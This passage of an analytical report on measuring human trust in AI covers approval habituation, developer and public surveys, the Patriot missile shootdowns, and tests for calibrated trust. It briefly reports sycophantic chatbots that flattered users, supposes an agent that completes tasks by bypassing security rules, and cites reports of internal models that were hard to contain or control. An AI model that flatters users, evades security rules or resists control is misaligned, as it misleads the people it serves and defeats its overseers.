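If *f* is zero, doubling *a* from 20 to 40 per cent doubles the interruption rate from 5 to 10 per cent, even though users want to correct the agent as often as before. If *f* is one quarter, the rate rises only from 5 to 6.9 per cent. For it to reach 9 per cent, users would also have to want more corrections, perhaps because they had learned to spot problems or were giving the agent harder tasks. *f* cannot be determined from the logs, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the change in supervision alone.

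An interruption does not always signal distrust, either. In Anthropic's sample, people most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 per cent). Others had received enough help to continue alone (7 per cent) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7 per cent). The agent also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it.

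The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness, because people who reach 750 sessions are enthusiasts who kept using the product, and they may have been more willing to let the agent act alone from the start. Following the same people from their first session would show whether experience made them more willing to do so.

People can also supervise agents less because supervision takes effort. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. This difference may not mean that they trusted the agents more on complex tasks, since approving every step of a long task is impractical.

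Intervention rates are easier to interpret alongside success rates. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This pattern is consistent with calibrated trust. If the success rate had fallen, the same drop in interventions would have been a warning sign of misplaced trust.

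### When approval becomes a habit

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate does not by itself justify the company's inference that many people were clicking without reading. If 99 per cent of the commands were safe and useful, a careful user would approve more than 97 per cent.

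Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does, and a bad plan can waste more of their time. The approval rate for commands is therefore a poor measure of trust in the agent as a whole.

Anthropic tested how carefully people read the requests by paying 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval becoming a habit. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change.

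Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where a program, not the user, checks the agent's actions. This makes later usage data harder to interpret. Users previously had to choose to let the agent work without asking, so doing so was at least weak evidence of trust. Now it may only mean that they haven't changed the default.

Habit and earned trust are also hard to separate when people review an AI's finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

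Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply learned that the code was good would have kept inspecting it as closely as before.

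The number of comments is a doubtful measure of how closely reviewers inspect code, though. A reviewer who reads good code closely may have nothing to say about it, so better code would produce both more approvals and fewer comments. The agents' code may have improved during the study, because the companies behind them released updates, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. Counting the faults later found in approved code would help to distinguish habit from earned trust. A rising share of faulty approvals would point to habit, while a steady or falling share would suggest that the agents had earned the extra trust.

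### What only users can report

None of these measures captures how it feels to work with an AI. Some developers in the 2025 trial said that using AI took less effort, even though the work took longer. One developer in METR's follow-up said of working without AI, "my head's going to explode if I try to do too much". An exhausting hour and an easy one count the same in a time log. If a developer prefers two easy hours to an hour and a half of hard concentration, the AI has done them some good, but the log shows only the extra half hour.

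Reports of tiredness or frustration are more reliable than the developers' estimates of speed, which require a guess about how long the work would have taken without the assistant. People know how they feel, at least when researchers ask them soon after the work.

Users' choices can support such reports. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. The question was hypothetical, and the answers varied widely. METR suggests repeating it with a real chance that participants lose access for a month. Even then, the answers would combine several benefits, such as less effort, faster work and not falling behind colleagues.

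Dignity is even harder to measure from outside. Someone who spends the day approving an agent's commands may feel trusted with an important job or reduced to pressing a button, and the log will be the same either way. Only the person can say how it feels. But people can feel respected by an AI that is not treating them well. Participants in the sycophancy experiments rated a chatbot higher on qualities such as truthfulness and integrity when it was told to take their side. Their ratings are good evidence that they felt well treated, but not that the chatbot was honest with them.

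User reports also leave out everyone else the AI affects. When flattery made participants less willing to apologise, some of the harm would have fallen on the friend or relative they were in conflict with, who never rated the chatbot. A programmer may enjoy an agent that writes code quickly while a colleague struggles to review it. To judge the burden such a system creates, researchers would have to ask the colleague too.

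## Surveys and case reports: what low trust has pointed to

Most of the studies so far asked people about one AI system they had just used or watched. Surveys reach far more people but often ask about AI in general. Case reports cover systems that people trusted or doubted when lives or money were at stake. With both, it is hard to tell why trust is low.

### Four causes of low trust

The simplest cause is poor performance. A program that often gives wrong answers deserves little trust for that task, even if nobody gets hurt.

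People may also distrust an AI's good choices when they don't understand them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that an AI may lose people's trust because it acts on more information than they have. For example, a navigation system might send a driver off a clear road because of an accident five miles ahead. The instruction seems odd to the driver, who doesn't know about the accident.

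Real danger is another cause of low trust. It differs from poor performance because a dangerous system may be very good at its task. For example, an agent that finishes every job by bypassing security rules is competent, and making it more competent would make it more dangerous.

Finally, people bring attitudes that have nothing to do with the particular system they are using. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for people who test military systems, describes anxiety about robots that comes from films or from unfamiliarity with the technology. It also describes people who expect automation to be nearly perfect and rarely forgive errors, so they lose most of their trust in a system after one small mistake. Prior attitudes can also raise trust, as when people assume that a machine must be fair because it has no emotions.

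Different people may distrust the same system for different reasons, which an average trust score doesn't show. The National Academies report mentions studies in which people split into a high-trust group and a low-trust group after very reliable automation failed. Such a split could produce an average of 4 out of 7 even if hardly anyone gave a 4.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much a low rating reveals about danger. Suppose that there are 100 AI systems, each of which people either trust or distrust:

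| Type of system | Number | Share that people distrust | Distrusted | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Safe but incomprehensible | 30 | 70% | 21 | 9 |
| Neither | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| All systems | 100 | 43% | 43 | 57 |

Of the 43 distrusted systems, 12 are unsafe (28 per cent) and 21 are safe but hard to understand (49 per cent). People distrust the other ten because of poor performance or their own prior attitudes. If we know only that people distrust a system, the best guess is that it is hard to understand.

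The rating still gives some information about danger. Inspectors with time to examine 43 systems would find 12 unsafe ones if they chose the distrusted systems, and about nine if they chose at random. But by inspecting only distrusted systems, they would miss the eight unsafe systems that people trust, which make up 14 per cent of all trusted systems.

Making safe systems easier to understand would make distrust a more specific warning than making people more alert to danger would. If more alert users distrusted 95 per cent of the unsafe systems, they would distrust 50 systems in all, and 19 of those (38 per cent) would be unsafe. If developers instead made the safe systems easier to understand, so that people distrusted only 20 per cent of the 30 that used to be incomprehensible, people would distrust 28 systems, and 12 of those (43 per cent) would be unsafe. However, the more alert users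 would catch seven more of the unsafe systems.

These percentages depend on how common each type of system is. If five of the 100 systems were unsafe and 65 were both safe and comprehensible, people would distrust 37 systems, only three of which would be unsafe.

### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey of software developers. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered the question about how much they trust the output of AI tools:

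| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reports that 87 per cent of developers have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Most of that increase probably comes from the new wording. The 2025 survey used a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", and someone who chose "somewhat distrust" that year could have chosen "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

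It is also doubtful whether that answer expresses trust. Trust, in Lee and See's sense, involves uncertainty and the possibility of harm, and easy checking removes most of both. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23 per cent, and counting only those who trust it with important decisions gives 7 per cent. The survey's headline figure could therefore be 7, 23 or 87 per cent, depending on which answers count as trust.

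The previous two surveys are easier to compare. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that trust in the accuracy of AI output fell from 43 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025. Distrust rose from 31 to 46 per cent, according to the technology newsletter Tech Brew (2025). Over the same period, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 62 to 79 per cent.

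Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) warns that adding a neutral answer in 2025 shifted some responses. But a neutral answer should draw people away from both trust and distrust, so it can't explain a 15-point rise in distrust.

The share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72 per cent in 2024 to 60 per cent in 2025, then rose to 62 per cent in 2026. The answer options for this question changed much less than those for the trust question, so it is a better guide to the latest trend. Its results suggest that attitudes improved only slightly in 2026, much less than the near-tripling in the trust figures implies.

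None of these surveys used a random sample. Our World in Data, which republishes some of the results, notes that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. A developer who now asks a chatbot every question may never see it, so the survey could be losing some of the people who rely most on AI.

### What the public says

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Their samples matched each country's adult population by age, gender and region. Of the respondents, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems and 66 per cent used AI regularly.

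Seventeen of the countries had also taken part in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Average results for those countries changed as follows:

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |

People probably also had different systems in mind in the two surveys. In 2022, they might have thought of "AI" as a voice assistant or a film recommendation, while two years later they probably thought of a chatbot that can write an essay and make up its references. A fall in trust between the surveys therefore doesn't mean that people had come to trust any particular system less, or that AI had become less trustworthy.

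Gillespie and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate what trust in AI depends on. By far the strongest predictor was confidence in institutions, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with −0.08 for concern about AI's risks. This measure covered whether people believed current laws make AI safe and whether they were confident that companies, governments and other bodies would use it in the public interest. The result suggests that when people rate "AI in general", much of their answer reflects their views of governments and companies. However, all the answers came from the same questionnaire, so the link may be inflated by people who tend to answer every question positively. Trust in AI could also make people more confident in the institutions that use it.

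A patient who can't assess a hospital's diagnostic program has good reason to judge it by whether the hospital is well run and the law is adequate. But a low trust rating based on that judgment would stay low if the program improved and the hospital did not.

### Why use can rise while trust falls

Trust and use generally go together when researchers compare groups of people. In the KPMG study, 57 per cent of people in emerging economies, such as India and Nigeria, were willing to trust AI and 80 per cent used it regularly, compared with 39 and 58 per cent in advanced economies. Over time, however, use rose while trust fell.

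The two patterns are compatible if AI became more useful to almost everyone. Take an invented example of a worker who thinks an AI's answers are right 80 per cent of the time. A right answer saves £5 and a wrong one costs £25, so using the AI changes the worker's position by

0.8 × £5 − 0.2 × £25 = −£1

on average, and the worker avoids it. Two years later, the worker has seen more mistakes and puts the AI's accuracy at 70 per cent. But the AI can now do larger jobs, so a right answer saves £12. The average result is

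0.7 × £12 − 0.3 × £25 = +£0.90

and the worker starts using it. In both years, a colleague with more trust would have had more reason to use the AI, which is why trust and use go together at any one time.

People's experience of AI's limits could also have lowered their trust directly. Gillespie and colleagues favour the explanation that people who use AI more see more of its errors and become more realistic. That would be good news, because it would mean trust was becoming better calibrated. But they did not test whether the people who started using AI were the ones whose trust fell, and news coverage could have had the same effect.

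Distrust also stops few people from using AI at work. In the KPMG study, 27 per cent of employees never used it at work. Of these, 58 per cent said AI was not helpful or necessary for their work, and only 12 per cent said they did not trust it. Those who avoided AI out of distrust therefore made up about 3 per cent of all employees. Many more employees felt pressure to use AI, and half felt they would be left behind if they didn't.

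People who report low trust in AI may still use it carelessly. About two-thirds of employees who used AI admitted relying on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. People have little reason to exaggerate such failings, so the true figures may be higher. A company that saw only its employees' low trust ratings might wrongly conclude that they were checking the AI's work.

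### Which reasons people give

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked developers what frustrated them about AI tools. They could choose several answers:

| Frustration | Share |
|---|---|
| Solutions that are almost right, but not quite | 66.0% |
| Debugging AI-generated code takes more time | 45.2% |
| Less confidence in one's own problem-solving | 20.0% |
| Hard to understand how or why the code works | 16.3% |
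| No problems so far | 4.0% |

Poor performance was therefore a much more common complaint than incomprehensibility. But the two are hard to separate here. Code that is almost right is frustrating partly because the fault is hard to see, and a developer who fully understood the code would find it sooner. People may also not realise that incomprehensibility is the problem. For example, a developer who misreads a correct but unusual solution will report that the AI made a mistake.

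Danger hardly appears on that list, because no answer mentioned it. When another question asked about AI agents, 81 per cent of respondents agreed that they were concerned about the security and privacy of data, and 87 per cent about accuracy. All six statements in that question described problems, so a tendency to agree with any statement would have inflated both figures. Reasons that respondents write in their own words would be less open to this bias, although they take longer to analyse.

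Distrust seems to be less of a barrier for frequent users. In a shorter survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI for 47 per cent of weekly users and 38 per cent of daily users. Regular use may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more often.

### The Patriot missile system

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify and engage targets automatically under human supervision. Razin and Alexander use it to show how trust can hide a danger. During the 1991 Gulf War, there were repeated reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, and an unpublished report later predicted further trouble. The Army and its main contractor nevertheless praised the system's success. The Patriot also failed to engage an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

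During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18C, killing three crew members. The operators had enough time to examine the tracks on their screens and stop each engagement. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators did not because the Army had trained them to trust the system, even when it reported something unusual.

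The early doubts were about friendly aircraft, and the two shootdowns confirmed them. The system's success against missiles was no evidence that it would avoid shooting down friendly aircraft, which is a different task. If a crew that had just watched nine successful interceptions had reported high trust, the rating would have been sincere and reasonable as a judgment of missile defence, but it would not have reflected the flaw that killed the three airmen.

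The Army's tests were also unlikely to reveal the danger. They included tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, while friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions in the war. Suppose there were roughly 20,000 missions. Two shootdowns would then be a rate of one in 10,000, and a test of 500 flights would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing even one. The real chance may have been lower, since many wartime flights had features that the tests lacked.

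Trust was only one of several contributing factors, and Razin and Alexander say removing any of them would have prevented the shootdowns. Less trusting operators might also have hesitated over a real missile. Operators needed calibrated trust, relying on the system against missiles and questioning it whenever a track might be an aircraft.

Razin and Alexander give Tesla as another example of excessive trust. In early 2022, the public trusted it more than any other company to develop safe self-driving cars, yet its vehicles accounted for 91 per cent of crashes involving such technology. This is weaker evidence than the Patriot case, because a company whose cars do most of the assisted driving will have most of the crashes even if drivers trust the cars no more than they should. Crashes per mile on similar roads, with and without the technology, would be more informative.

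### Executives and audit errors

Mitchell (2026), in *Australian executives trust AI despite audit error findings*, reported on a survey by Workiva, which sells software for company reporting. In the survey, 79 per cent of Australian executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that nobody had reviewed, and 21 per cent said internal audits had discovered AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company.

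These figures don't establish overtrust, although the word "despite" in the headline implies it. Since 79 and 21 add up to 100, the executives who knew of such errors could be exactly the ones who lacked confidence. To show that executives ignored the audits, Workiva would need to report how confident executives were at the companies where auditors had found errors.

The audit figure is still useful because it doesn't depend on whether executives like AI. It probably underestimates how many companies have had such errors, since some may not audit their AI output. An executive could be very confident simply because they have never commissioned an audit. A company that relied on executives' confidence instead of audits would have had no way to find the errors.

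### Staff who doubt their own companies' models

In November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Drawing on more than two dozen sources, it reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

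These employees doubted the models because of what the models could do. An employee could call a model reliable and competent but still think it too dangerous to release, and a single trust score would not show both judgments.

Nobody outside the companies can yet say whether the fears are justified. The employees have seen tests that the public has not, so their distrust is better evidence than a typical survey answer. But the two dozen sources are not a random sample, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Other employees may keep quiet because their employer would profit from a release. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would show how common the worry is, though it would still measure only opinion.

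If the staff had trusted these models because they performed well, fewer people might have asked whether anyone could control them. Ordinary users would be even less likely to notice a lack of control. They would see a capable assistant and rate it highly, much as users approved of the flattering GPT-4o update.

### How to separate the causes

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests combining people's answers with an independent check of the AI's accuracy. In its example, a radiologist regularly reports whether she understands an AI's recommendations and whether its statements of uncertainty seem right, while researchers analyse how accurate the recommendations were. If she distrusts an accurate system, something other than its average performance is causing the distrust.

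The check has to use the true diagnoses. In CSET's example, the radiologist gains confidence because the AI consistently agrees with her. But she and the AI would also agree when they made the same mistake, so checking for agreement would miss those errors.

A prediction test can then show whether people understand the AI. Researchers stop a recording before one of the AI's choices and ask users what it will do next. With four options, guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. If users predict 30 per cent of the choices correctly, they hardly understand the system, which is a plausible reason for their distrust. If they predict 80 per cent and still distrust it, they probably dislike something they understand. Researchers could also ask what the AI was trying to achieve, because people can learn a pattern without knowing its purpose.

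Another experiment changes the explanation while the behaviour stays the same. Everyone watches the same recorded choices, some of them good and some bad by an objective standard. One group sees no explanation, another sees true explanations, and a third sees empty ones that only sound informative. The empty explanations matter because Razin and Alexander cite research in which the mere appearance of transparency was enough to raise trust. Here are some invented results on a scale from 1 to 7:

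| Average trust | Good choices | Bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Empty explanation | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| True explanation | 4.5 | 2.0 |

True explanations raise trust in the good choices by 1.5 points compared with no explanation. But an empty explanation raises it by 1 point, so only half a point comes from the true explanation's content. When a true explanation reveals a bad choice, trust falls two points below its level with an empty explanation, which is stronger evidence of understanding.

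Researchers can measure prior attitudes by asking the same trust questions before people first use the system. If trust is low before use and rises steadily with experience, the low initial trust probably came from the system's reputation. Researchers can also give a random half of the participants a false or neutral name for the system's maker, much as experimenters vary the labels "human" and "AI".

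Comparing experts with novices helps too, but it needs an objective check. Experts may be noticing real errors or reacting to unfamiliar conventions, as with the experienced Hanabi players who disliked a learned partner. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 47 per cent of developers with more than ten years' experience distrusted AI output, compared with 44 per cent of people learning to code. A gap this small could easily come from differences in the work the two groups do. Researchers could ask experts to mark each choice they object to, as players could in the larger Hanabi experiment, and then test whether those choices led to worse results.

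None of these tests shows that a system is safe, because a system can be both hard to understand and dangerous. No system was both in the worked example, but suppose six of the 12 unsafe systems that people distrusted were also hard to predict. If inspectors assumed that unpredictability fully explained the distrust, they would set aside 27 of the 43 systems and dismiss half of the dangers that people had noticed. Developers can use a prediction test to learn what to improve, but inspectors should not use it as a reason to skip a system.

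Researchers therefore need an audit for harm that does not depend on anyone's opinion. The auditors should not know the trust ratings, and they should examine some trusted systems as well. In the worked example, they could inspect all 43 distrusted systems and a random third of the 57 trusted ones. They would find the 12 unsafe distrusted systems and, on average, between two and three of the eight unsafe trusted ones. They could then multiply the number of unsafe trusted systems they found by three to roughly estimate how many unsafe systems users trusted.

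An audit can also miss harms that nobody thought to look for, as the Patriot's tests did. People who distrust a system can help by describing the moment that worried them, so auditors can recreate and vary the situation. One accurate description could be useful even if the person's trust rating was badly biased.
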